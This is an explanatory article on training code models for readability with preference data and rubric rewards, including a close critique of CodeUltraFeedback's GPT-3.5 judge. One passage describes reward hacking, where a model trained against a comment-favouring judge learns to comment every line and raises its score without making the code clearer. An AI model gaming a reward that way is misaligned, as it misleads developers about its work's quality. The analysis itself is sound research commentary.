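# Preference Data and Rubric Rewards for Readable Code

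## What readable code means and how preference training works

Code readability is how easily a programmer can understand code by reading it. People who train language models to write code mostly reward them for programs that pass tests, which run the code but don't measure its readability. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than fifty papers on these and other rewards, and notes that a program can work correctly and still be slow or hard to follow.

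Preference data and rubric rewards are two attempts to measure the readability that tests leave out. Preference data are sets of answers that a person or another model has compared and marked as better or worse. A rubric reward is a score against a written list of criteria. Both require someone to decide first what "readable" means, and programmers use the word loosely.

### Readability, style and maintainability

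*Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010) defines readability as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand". It distinguishes readability from complexity, which comes from the problem being solved. Code for a tax rule with nine exceptions has to handle all nine, but the programmer chooses the names, line breaks and spacing. *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability* (Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2017) similarly distinguishes readability, the effort needed to get at the information in the code, from understandability, which depends on how complex that information is.

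Style means following the conventions of a language or team, such as how to name things, how to indent, and which idioms to prefer. Buse and Weimer treated style separately from readability because such conventions mainly serve to keep different developers' work uniform. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024), a preference dataset, also has separate categories for readability and coding style.

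Maintainability is how easily programmers can correct or extend code later without breaking it. It overlaps with readability, because programmers cannot safely change code they don't understand, but code can have one without the other. For example, a function that computes delivery charges might have a helpful comment on every line but also have the sales-tax rate typed in as 0.2 in six places. The function is easy to read, but a programmer who changes the rate must find all six places and will get no warning if they miss one. Conversely, a dense piece of code might take an afternoon to understand but let a newcomer add a rule by adding one row to a table.

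Buse and Weimer found that functions with low scores on their readability metric were more likely to have needed a bug fix, though they described the correlations as moderate. Other writers treat maintainability as part of readability. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) defines readability as how easy code is to understand and maintain. A judge using that definition could reasonably mark the delivery function up for its comments or down for its six copies of the tax rate.

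### The first human ratings

In the autumn of 2008, Buse and Weimer asked 120 computer science students to score the same 100 fragments of Java, averaging 7.7 lines each, from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). They did not formally define "readable" because they wanted the students to use their own notions of it. On average, a student's scores correlated with the group's mean scores at 0.55, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So people share some sense of what readable code looks like, but their personal tastes also differ a good deal.

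Buse and Weimer then trained a classifier on surface features such as line length and the number of names per line. It sorted about 80% of the fragments correctly into more and less readable, and its scores had a 0.71 correlation with the group mean, a higher correlation than the typical student's. The classifier had an advantage over any one student because it was built to predict the average, which removes individual taste. Among the features, blank lines mattered more than comments.

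Scalabrino and colleagues wanted whole methods (functions that belong to a class) instead of fragments. From 13,044 methods of 10 to 50 lines in four open-source Java projects, they selected 200 that covered a wide range of features and invited 30 students to rate each from 1 to 5. Only nine students finished the task, which took at least two hours. The researchers averaged the nine scores and labelled a method readable if its average was at least 3.6, the mean of the whole set. In this dataset and in later work that reuses its labels, "readable" therefore means "at least average among these 200 methods".

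Troshin and Chirkova did reuse them, to test whether the internal representations of the code models of the time contained information about readability. Simple classifiers built on those representations did barely better than classifiers that only counted words.

The older work may not carry over fully to code written by language models. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) had 390 programmers assess 120 AI-generated Java snippets and found only a limited correlation between their judgments and the scores of existing readability models. Older models also don't account for differences between readers. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) classes the models of Buse and Weimer, Scalabrino and colleagues, and others as "generalist", meaning that they rate a snippet the same way for every reader.

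### Two functions that pass the same tests

Suppose the task is to take a list of daily rainfall figures and return the length of the longest run of days without rain. Here is one answer:

```python
def longest_dry_spell(rainfall_mm):
    """Return the length of the longest run of days without rain."""
    longest = current = 0
    for amount in rainfall_mm:
        if amount == 0:
            current += 1
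            longest = max(longest, current)
        else:
            current = 0
    return longest
```

And here is another:

```python
def longest_dry_spell(r):
    return max(map(len, "".join("x" if a else " " for a in r).split("x")))
```

The short version turns the rainfall into a string, with an x for each wet day and a space for each dry one. It then splits the string at every x and returns the length of the longest piece. It is correct, and both functions return 2 for `[0, 0, 3, 0]`, 3 for `[4, 0, 0, 0]` and 0 for an empty list. The short version also follows the usual Python layout rules, with four-space indents and no line over 79 characters, so it would pass a check of layout alone.

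If somebody asks for days with less than 1 mm to count as dry, both versions need only a tiny edit, once the programmer has worked out where to make it. If somebody then asks for the date the dry spell began, the long version needs another variable or two, while most programmers would rewrite the short version from scratch.

### What a test reward does with them

Many coding models learn by reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model under training is the policy. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to the same task, each answer *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage:

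$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In a group of four answers, the clear function and the cryptic one both pass, and each earns 1. The third never resets its count after rain, and the fourth misses a dry spell that runs to the end of the list, so both fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if it is computed by dividing by the number of answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

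| Answer | Passes the tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear loop | yes | 1 | +1 |
| Cryptic one-liner | yes | 1 | +1 |
| Never resets the count | no | 0 | −1 |
| Misses a spell at the end | no | 0 | −1 |

So training reinforces the clear version and the cryptic version equally. More tests would not change this, because the two functions give the same output for every list of numbers.

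The advantage then enters the full objective, which training maximizes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here *yᵢ* is an answer, |*yᵢ*| is its length in tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and *ρ* is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio far in one update. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the policy from before reinforcement learning. GRPO makes the model more likely to write answers that score above their group's average and less likely to write those that score below it.

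The factor 1/|*yᵢ*|, however, gives every answer the same total weight, so each token of a short answer gets a bigger push than each token of a long one. In a toy example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the tokens of a four-token answer receive gradients of 0.25 and those of a seven-token answer receive 0.14. This works against the clear function, which is much longer than the cryptic one. Some variants of the algorithm average differently and avoid this effect.

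### Ways to add a readability signal

The simplest signal is an absolute score. A person or a language-model judge (a model prompted to grade other models' answers) reads one answer against a rubric and gives it a score, such as 4 out of 5. In a pairwise choice, the judge reads two answers to the same task and picks one. Choosing is often easier than scoring, but it doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was. Scores can be converted into pairs by treating a higher-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

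Much of this work relies on model judges because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and a model label less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are more consistent but more biased. This bias is a problem for readability because noise averages out over thousands of pairs, but if a judge consistently favors long comments, the model trained on its labels will learn to favor them too.

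**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses only the good answers. Given a task *x* and an example answer *y*, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where *π* is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. SFT makes the model more likely to write answers like the examples. If the examples are readable, some of that should rub off, but the model never meets the cryptic function with a label marking it as the worse choice.

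**The Bradley-Terry model** turns pairwise choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer *y₁* to answer *y₂* depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 between two answers' scores means a judge is equally likely to pick either one, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of picking the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The model thus assumes that judges pick the better answer more reliably the further apart the two are. To train a reward model, developers take a language model that outputs a single number and adjust it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities,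 so a reward model's output has no fixed zero, and a 3 from a reward model can't be compared with a 3 on a five-point rubric.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to raise the reward without straying far from a reference model. They showed that the best policy for any reward *r* satisfies

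$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The quantity *Z*(*x*) is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the task. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same task, so *Z* cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy, the reference model and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(y_w)-d_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad d_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

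Here *y_w* is the chosen answer and *y_l* the rejected one. The quantity *d* is positive when the policy gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and *β* sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in training.

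The formula does not include the reason for a choice. If the clear rainfall function is *y_w* and the cryptic one is *y_l*, the chosen answer has descriptive names and a plain loop, but it also has a docstring, more lines and more tokens. Which of these features the model learns depends on what the other pairs have in common. If the chosen answers are nearly always longer, it may mostly learn to write longer answers.

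The remaining option is to reward readability during reinforcement learning, by adding a rubric score or a reward model's output to the test result. Suppose the trainers add up to 0.4 for readability, and only to answers that pass. The clear function now scores 1.4 and the cryptic one 1.0, and the four advantages become about +1.30, +0.65, −0.97 and −0.97. GRPO still reinforces the cryptic function, but half as strongly as the clear one. Later in training, when all four answers pass, a group with two clear and two cryptic functions scores 1.4, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.0. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the cryptic functions less likely.

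A bonus of 0.004 in the last calculation would have given the same four advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, however small it is. Lambert describes this as a known bias of GRPO towards groups whose rewards hardly vary. Once most answers pass, a trivial or accidental difference in the judge's scores can therefore change the model as much as the difference between working and broken code did earlier.

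### Three claims to keep apart

A study of readability training can support three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

1. A judge can recognise readable code.
2. A trained model scores higher with that judge.
3. The trained model's code is easier for people to work with.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with programmers' verdicts on the same code tests whether the judge recognises readable code. That code should resemble what the judge will later grade. Buse and Weimer's classifier did well on fragments of human-written Java, but the weak correlation in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models* shows that one can assume little when the code comes from a language model.

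It is easy to show that a trained model scores higher with the judge, since training optimized the model for the judge's preferences. Researchers often run this comparison on tasks the model has not seen. This is good practice because it checks whether the model has memorized its training examples, but it doesn't check whether the score was the right thing to raise. Lambert calls the first failure overfitting and the second over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising on any task tested while the quality it stood for levels off and then falls. Raising a reward without improving what it was meant to measure is also called reward hacking.

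The most direct way to test whether training made the model's code easier to work with is to give programmers code it wrote before and after training, then measure how fast they find a bug or how often their changes break something. This is slow and expensive, so researchers often have to use a substitute measure that played no part in the training.

Training can raise a judge's scores without making code easier to read. For example, a judge that gives commented code higher scores may agree well with programmers on ordinary code, because people who comment carefully often write carefully too. But a model trained against that judge learns to comment every line, which raises its scores. The programmer who inherits the code then has twice as much to read and, as Scalabrino and colleagues warned about poor comments, loses time on them before getting to the code.

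## Scoring answers against a written rubric: CodeUltraFeedback

In 2024 Weyssow and colleagues built CodeUltraFeedback by having GPT-3.5 grade 40,000 answers to programming tasks against written rubrics. They trained a small model on the grades. This training raised the model's scores a lot when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but the stage that used the grades added almost nothing when the stronger GPT-4 was the judge.

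The journal version (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2026) came out in March, but every model in the experiment is now several generations old. The design is still worth studying closely because later projects have used much the same steps, and because few published results show so plainly how much can depend on the choice of judge.

### Building the dataset

The tasks come from Magicoder Evol-Instruct, a set of programming instructions that a language model rewrote to make them harder. Weyssow and colleagues drew 10,000 of them at random (more would have cost too much in OpenAI fees) and assigned 2,000 to each of five "coding preferences": instruction following, code explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. GPT-3.5 graded each answer only on the preference assigned to its task. So 8,000 of the 40,000 answers have a readability grade, and the dataset doesn't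 record whether the most readable of them were also slow or badly explained.

The researchers randomly picked four models from a pool of 14 to answer each task. The pool included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, general chat models such as Llama-2-70B-Chat, and open coding models such as DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama in several sizes. They wanted variety because four answers from one model tend to look alike, which leaves a judge few differences to assess.

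The researchers added a "principle", a short description of the preference, to each model's prompt. ChatGPT had written ten principles for each preference, and each model got one at random, so the four models answered differently worded prompts. This is a flaw in the pairs because DPO treats both answers in a pair as responses to the same prompt. How serious it is depends on the preference. For example, one coding-style principle calls for succinct code, while another stresses code that is easy to maintain. A model given the first might write terse code and lose to a model given the second, and the resulting preference would reflect the difference between the principles more than the difference between the models.

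The readability principles avoid this problem because all ten are near-paraphrases of each other. However, all ten also call for comments and documentation, so every model that answered a readability task was first instructed to comment its code, then graded partly on how fully it did so.

GPT-3.5 then received the rubric and all four answers in a single prompt, and returned a rating from 1 to 5 and a short written reason for each answer. The researchers expected grading the answers together to make the ratings more consistent, and requiring reasons to make them less arbitrary. Grading together also makes the ratings partly relative, so the same answer might get a 4 next to three weak ones and a 3 next to three strong ones. This does little harm if the ratings are only used to rank answers to the same task.

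GPT-3.5, the judge, gave GPT-4's answers an average readability score of 4.14 and its own answers 3.71. The best open model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct, averaged 3.46, and the weakest of the 14 models averaged 2.69. Weyssow and colleagues took it as a good sign that GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4 above itself, and an early version of their paper called this impartiality. The result shows that GPT-3.5 wasn't simply putting its own answers first, but an impartial judge could still be scoring something other than readability.

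### What counted as readable

CodeUltraFeedback argues that static analysis (using a program to check code without running it) can't assess readability properly, because it enforces rules without understanding language. According to the paper, tests can't either, but a language model can tell whether a comment adds anything or a variable name helps.

Their description of the readability preference covers the structure and style of code as well as its comments. The rubric that GPT-3.5 worked from is narrower. It opens by telling the judge to assess "how comments and documentation contribute to understanding the code's logic, purpose, and operation". Four criteria follow: clarity, conciseness, relevance and comprehensibility. The first three are partly or wholly about comments and documentation, and only comprehensibility leaves them out. The score levels, slightly shortened, are these:

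| Rating | Level | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Hard to follow, with little or no helpful commenting |
| 2 | Basic | Minimal comments or documentation, offering limited insight |
| 3 | Good | Reasonably clear, with comments that aid understanding |
| 4 | Very good | Code and comments are clear and concise, so the logic is easy to grasp |
| 5 | Excellent | Clear, concise and comprehensive comments that open the code to all users |

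All five levels mention comments or documentation, although blank lines mattered more than comments in Buse and Weimer's study. No level mentions names, nesting, layout or the length of functions, but a judge could consider these under "clarity". The separate rubric for coding style fills some of these gaps, since it covers whether code is easy to read, easy to modify and idiomatic.

Consider the cryptic rainfall function from the previous section with three comments added:

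```python
def longest_dry_spell(r):
    # Mark each wet day with an "x" and each dry day with a space.
    # Split the string at every "x", so that each piece is one dry spell.
    # Return the length of the longest piece.
    return max(map(len, "".join("x" if a else " " for a in r).split("x")))
```

On a literal reading of the rubric, the cryptic version with comments earns at least a 3 and perhaps a 4. The version with a plain loop and descriptive names could earn a 2, because it has only a one-line docstring, which might count as "minimal" commenting. The comments help readers of the cryptic version, but the statement itself is unchanged and no easier to extend.

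An example that Weyssow and colleagues printed from the dataset suggests that GPT-3.5 read the rubric this way. The task was to write a ternary search in Python (a search that repeatedly cuts a range into three parts) and to illustrate each critical stage. GPT-3.5 gave GPT-4's answer a 5, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's a 4, Mistral-7B's a 3 and CodeLlama-13B's a 2. Its reason for the 2 begins "The code is clear, but the comments are minimal". It also objected that the comments didn't cover the relevance of ternary search among algorithms in general, and it praised GPT-4's answer for including a comparison with binary search.

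The task did require an explanation of the stages, so sparse comments were a shortcoming. The rubric also includes conciseness and relevance, which should count against padding. Even so, the judge gave the answer with clear code the second-lowest rating for readability, and gave another answer the highest rating partly because it included a comparison of two algorithms, which belongs in a textbook more than in a source file.

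### Training a small model on the ratings

Weyssow and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Meta. It was small enough to train on one 24-gigabyte graphics card, and its average rating of 3.07 across the five preferences left plenty of room for improvement.

They began with supervised fine-tuning on the part of Magicoder Evol-Instruct that they hadn't used for CodeUltraFeedback, 100,772 tasks with answers by GPT-4. They held back 5% of these for evaluation and made three training passes over the rest. This stage used none of the ratings, so the small model learned to imitate GPT-4's answers regardless of their quality.

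The researchers next trained the model with DPO, setting aside 500 of the 10,000 rated tasks for testing. For each of the other 9,500, they took the highest-rated answer as chosen and the lowest-rated as rejected, breaking ties at random. After five passes over these pairs, the model had overfitted them, and the researchers noted that overfitting went along with better performance. This is not surprising if GPT-3.5 is grading the test, since a model that has learned GPT-3.5's ratings more thoroughly should do better on it.

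The 500 held-out tasks, 100 for each preference, make up the benchmark, first called CODAL-Bench and later renamed CodeUltraFeedback-Bench. The judge scores each answer separately. It is instructed to start by comparing the answer with a reference answer by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and it gives its reasons before a score from 1 to 10. For readability, the prompt lists the same four criteria that GPT-3.5 had used to label the training data, so the benchmark tests the model on new tasks but uses the definition of readability it was trained on.

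With GPT-3.5 as judge and GPT-3.5's own answers as references, the scores were as follows:

| Preference | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Change from adding DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 4.86 | 5.33 | 5.32 | −0.01 |
| Code explanation | 6.30 | 6.61 | 7.83 | +1.22 |
| Complexity and efficiency | 6.16 | 6.55 | 7.89 | +1.34 |
| Readability | 6.42 | 7.31 | 7.99 | +0.68 |
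| Coding style | 6.27 | 6.76 | 7.78 | +1.02 |
| Average | 6.00 | 6.51 | 7.36 | +0.85 |

Readability rose by 1.57 points in all. More than half of that gain came from SFT, which trained the model to copy GPT-4's answers, and the rest came from DPO on the readability ratings. Readability was the only preference on which SFT alone made a statistically significant difference. This split may depend on the order of the stages, however. When the researchers skipped SFT and applied DPO to the original model, its readability score rose to 7.93, nearly the same as with both stages. Either stage alone could apparently produce much of the gain in GPT-3.5's readability scores.

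### The same models with a different judge

The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the models, and had GPT-3.5 judge them again with GPT-4's answers as references. These scores are averages over the five preferences. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt in HumanEval+, a set of Python problems with extensive tests.

| Model | GPT-3.5 judging, GPT-3.5 references | GPT-3.5 judging, GPT-4 references | GPT-4 judging, GPT-4 references | HumanEval+ pass@1 |
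|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.00 | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33.2% |
| SFT only | 6.51 | 5.83 | 5.84 | 45.6% |
| DPO only | 7.15 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 35.8% |
| SFT and DPO | 7.36 | 7.08 | 5.85 | 36.7% |

Adding DPO after SFT raised the score by 0.85 points with GPT-3.5, which had labelled the data, as the judge, and by 0.01 points with GPT-4. However, the two judges also used different reference answers. When both used GPT-4's references, the gap was larger, with a gain of 1.25 points under GPT-3.5 and again 0.01 under GPT-4.

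The two judges also ranked the SFT-only and DPO-only models in opposite order. With GPT-4's references, GPT-3.5 scored the DPO-only model almost a point higher than the SFT-only model. GPT-4 scored the SFT-only model 0.76 points higher.

Weyssow and colleagues' headline claim, that their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed models with around 34 billion parameters, also depends on the choice of judge. Their model beat CodeLlama-34B-Instruct with both judges, but it beat WizardCoder-33B only when GPT-3.5 was judging, by 7.08 to 6.26 with GPT-4's references. With GPT-4 as judge, their model lost to WizardCoder-33B by 5.85 to 6.75 and also fell behind the similarly sized DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which scored 6.32.

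The abstract of the journal version by Weyssow and colleagues reports average improvements of 22.7% with GPT-3.5 as judge and 29.7% with GPT-4. The first figure is the rise from 6.00 to 7.36. The second matches the rise from 5.46 to 7.08, which the 2024 preprint lists as GPT-3.5 judging against GPT-4's references. The preprint's scores with GPT-4 as judge give an improvement of 23.9%. The abstract therefore appears to describe a change of references as a change of judge. Even the 23.9% improvement is weak evidence about the value of the ratings, because SFT accounts for 1.12 of the 1.13 points gained.

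None of these figures isolates readability, because the comparison of judges covers only the average across the five preferences. An average gain of 0.01 could combine a real gain in readability with an offsetting loss on another preference, or it could reflect no real change in any of them.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The simplest explanation is that DPO trained the model to match GPT-3.5's preferences. The training pairs reflected those preferences, and GPT-3.5 then gave higher scores to answers that matched them. GPT-4 had different preferences, so its scores stayed flat, even though 5.85 out of 10 left plenty of room to rise. If this explanation is right, most of the score increase from DPO didn't reflect better code.

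However, GPT-4 may not have been a neutral judge either. SFT had trained the model on roughly 96,000 GPT-4 answers, and GPT-4 may favor answers that resemble its own. With the same references, SFT raised the score by 1.12 points when GPT-4 judged but by only 0.37 when GPT-3.5 did. If GPT-4 was rewarding a familiar style, DPO might have improved the code while moving it away from that style, so that the two effects cancelled out. Weyssow and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might prefer certain styles of response, and they called for more research on how the choice of judge affects scores.

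One problem with this explanation is that DPO probably didn't move the model very far from GPT-4's style. GPT-4 was one of the four models that answered about two tasks in seven, and it earned the highest average ratings, so it probably wrote a good share of the chosen answers. The experiment can't settle whether the explanation is right, but a better test would repeat the SFT stage with answers from an unrelated model and check whether the gain, as judged by GPT-4, was still as large.

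Another possible explanation is the models' correctness. SFT raised pass@1 on HumanEval+ from 33.2% to 45.6%, and adding DPO lowered it to 36.7%, undoing about 70% of the gain. The researchers called this a slight reduction and attributed it to the DPO objective, which favors highly rated answers whether or not they work. The journal abstract reports a 10.5% relative improvement in pass@1, which is correct relative to the original model, but pass@1 fell by almost 20% relative to the SFT model.

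A drop in correctness would lower GPT-4's ratings more than GPT-3.5's. When Weyssow and colleagues had both judges rate the trained model's HumanEval+ solutions, GPT-4 gave clearly higher ratings to those that passed the tests, while GPT-3.5 rated passing and failing solutions almost the same. So perhaps DPO made the code more readable but also broke more of it, and only GPT-4's ratings reflected the breakage. However, the prompt for that experiment included the tests and an instruction to assess correctness. The benchmark's readability prompt includes neither, so bugs may have affected GPT-4's ratings less there.

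The scores help a little in weighing these explanations. The model with DPO alone and the model with both stages were about equally likely to write working code, at 35.8% and 36.7%, but GPT-4 scored them 5.08 and 5.85. Correctness can't explain a gap that size, at least if the HumanEval+ results carry over to the benchmark's tasks. The model must have picked up something else from GPT-4's answers, which could be style or some merit that neither measure captures. The SFT model and the model with both stages got nearly identical scores from GPT-4 despite a gap of nine points in pass@1. If GPT-4 was marking down broken code, DPO must have improved something else enough to make up for it.

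Judges may also prefer longer answers, which the researchers acknowledged even though they had designed the grading to prevent it. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to preference training that reused the dataset, found that the preferred answers in CodeUltraFeedback averaged 427.6 tokens and the rejected ones 400.6, a gap of about 7%. The gap was 32% in UltraFeedback, the general-purpose dataset whose method Weyssow and colleagues had adapted. The CodeUltraFeedback pairs would therefore have given a model a fairly weak signal to write longer answers. But these figures combine all five preferences, and the gap could be wider for readability, where the rubric favors thorough comments.

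Counting comment lines before and after DPO, and measuring the code with comments excluded, would help separate these explanations. If the model wrote more comments but its names and structure stayed the same, it learned to annotate its code rather than to write it more clearly.

The evidence is better for SFT. The model solved many more problems after SFT, and both judges scored it higher, although only the gain in readability was statistically significant with GPT-3.5 as judge. DPO alone also raised the model's score from GPT-4 by 0.36 points and its pass@1 by 2.6 percentage points, so the ratings probably had some value for a model that hadn't yet learned from GPT-4. Only the judge that wrote the ratings found any further benefit for a model that had.

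### Comparing the judges with people

The first version of the paper didn't compare the judges with human raters. A later version added a check on 100 answers from the benchmark, 20 for each preference. Two of the authors rated the answers, all of which came from the model trained with both SFT and DPO. The researchers then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

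Here *pₒ* is the share of answers on which two raters agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For readability the results were:

| Raters | Kappa for readability |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and the first person | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 and the second person | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 and the first person | 0.48 |
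| GPT-4 and the second person | 0.43 |
| The two people | 0.64 |

GPT-3.5 agreed closely with both people, while GPT-4 did not. This seems to support GPT-3.5's scores, and GPT-4's flat scores might reflect how GPT-4 judges more than the effect of the training. Weyssow and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 may be a reliable substitute for human judgment on readability.

But they counted two ratings as agreeing if they differed by at most two points on the ten-point scale, so a 6 and an 8 count as agreement. Two people choosing numbers from 1 to 10 at random would be that close 44% of the time, and would match exactly 10% of the time. Kappa can correct for this if the chance term uses the same tolerance, but it can't correct for a steady difference between raters. A judge that always scored two points below a person would have a *pₒ* of 1, and therefore a perfect kappa.

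This tolerance is wide compared with the effect the experiment was meant to detect. The readability score rose by 1.57 points in total during training, but the tolerance allows a two-point error in the measured gain. For example, a person might give a 7 to both an answer from before training and one from after, while the judge gives them 6 and 8. Both of the judge's ratings would count as agreement because each is within a point of the person's.

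The tolerance could also explain why GPT-3.5 agreed with each person better than the two people agreed with each other. If one person rates an answer 5 and the other rates it 9, they disagree, but a judge that rates it 7 agrees with both. Leniency may also have contributed. The two people tended to give higher ratings than either model, GPT-3.5's ratings were distributed more like theirs, and GPT-4 spread its ratings more evenly over the scale. Raters who mostly use the upper end of a scale will often be within two points of each other, even if they disagree about which answers are best.

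The sample is also only 20 answers, so one changed verdict moves the raw agreement by five percentage points. The raters also wrote the paper, so they knew the rubric and the purpose of the experiment. Their verdicts on readability were therefore probably closer to the judge's than those of a programmer who had never seen the rubric would be.

Most importantly, the two people rated only answers from the trained model. Their ratings give some evidence on whether GPT-3.5 can recognise readable code, and usefully test it on the kind of code it was grading. But they can't show whether the code had improved. For that, the raters would also have needed to see answers from before DPO, preferably without knowing which were which.

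The researchers also noted that the method needs a model capable enough to stand in for people, that they picked the benchmark's tasks at random without checking their quality, and that the grading depends on reference answers. They recommended trying more judges, including small open models trained on the dataset's own ratings and reasons. Such models would make judging cheaper, but one trained on GPT-3.5's ratings would probably inherit its bias toward comments.

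### Later models trained on the data

*RLHF Workflow* later used the ratings to train reward models built on Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta. Four answers to a task make six possible pairs, and after dropping ties and unusable samples, the project had 50,156 pairs from 9,938 tasks. It mixed these with nine other datasets, and they made up about 6% of the combined pairs. CodeUltraFeedback was the only dataset in the mix that relied on GPT-3.5 for its labels. People had labelled four of the others, and GPT-4 had labelled five.

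That mixture combined the five preferences. The reward model was trained on only the task and the two answers, with no rubric to indicate whether the chosen answer had won on readability or efficiency. The project mentioned adding rubrics to the training data as an idea for future work. Its reward models did well on a general benchmark of reasoning, including code, but CodeUltraFeedback made up so little of the data that it is impossible to say what it contributed.

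*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, another reward model that built on this work. ArmoRM scores answers on 19 separate objectives, such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combines the scores. Its developers started from the Llama 3 8B reward model from *RLHF Workflow*. They trained a new final layer to produce the 19 scores and left the rest of the network unchanged. A developer who downloads a reward model like this may not know that GPT-3.5's ratings of comments had a small influence on it.

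Other projects followed the same general recipe with their own data, and some had a different idea of readable code. *Mellum* (2025) describes a model that completes code inside a programmer's editor. After SFT, the model still wrote verbose code that was hard to read, so its developers had a language model score several of its outputs for each input and used the good and bad ones for DPO. They reported that the result was more compact and readable. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), which compares SFT and DPO on six qualities of code, also treats conciseness as an aid to readability. It measures complexity by counting the independent paths through a program, a number that comments don't affect. An answer with a comment on every stage would be a strong candidate for a 5 under the CodeUltraFeedback rubric, but might well lose to a shorter one in either of these projects.

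## Making preference pairs from a model's own answers

CodeUltraFeedback needed 14 models to write its answers and GPT-3.5 to grade them. Preference pairs can also be made without other models, by having the model in training write both answers and using test results to choose the better one. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) did this with five small open models in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*. Among the instruction-tuned models, readability rose in two and fell in three, and the average change was close to zero. These scores give little support to the paper's conclusion that training improves code quality more reliably than correctness. The likely reason is that the preferred answer in each pair was the one that worked, whether or not it was easier to read.

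The design avoids a problem with CodeUltraFeedback, where a model could raise its score simply by learning the judge's labels. GPT-3.5 judged the trained models here but had no part in labelling the pairs.

### How a model writes its own pairs

The method adapts the pipeline from *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024), which produces SFT data without human labels or a stronger model's answers. The pipeline starts from 250,000 documented Python functions in The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code. For each function, a base model lists the programming concepts involved, such as pattern matching, and writes a new task that uses them. It then writes several answers to the task, each with its own tests. The pipeline runs the tests and keeps one passing answer at random.

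Sivapiran and Uddin paired a random passing answer, as the chosen one, with a random non-empty failing answer, as the rejected one. They did this for Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose model, and for four coding models: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B, and the 1.3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Coder. Each model had one set of pairs for correctness and another for quality. The quality set was split equally among the five preferences in CODAL, the benchmark released with CodeUltraFeedback, so a set of 60,000 pairs had 12,000 for readability.

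The researchers first trained each model with SFT on the chosen answers, for about 120,000 steps or two passes over the data. They then trained it for as long again with either DPO or a related method called BoNBoN. They did this for both the base version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version, which has also learned to carry out requests.

### What a readability label recorded

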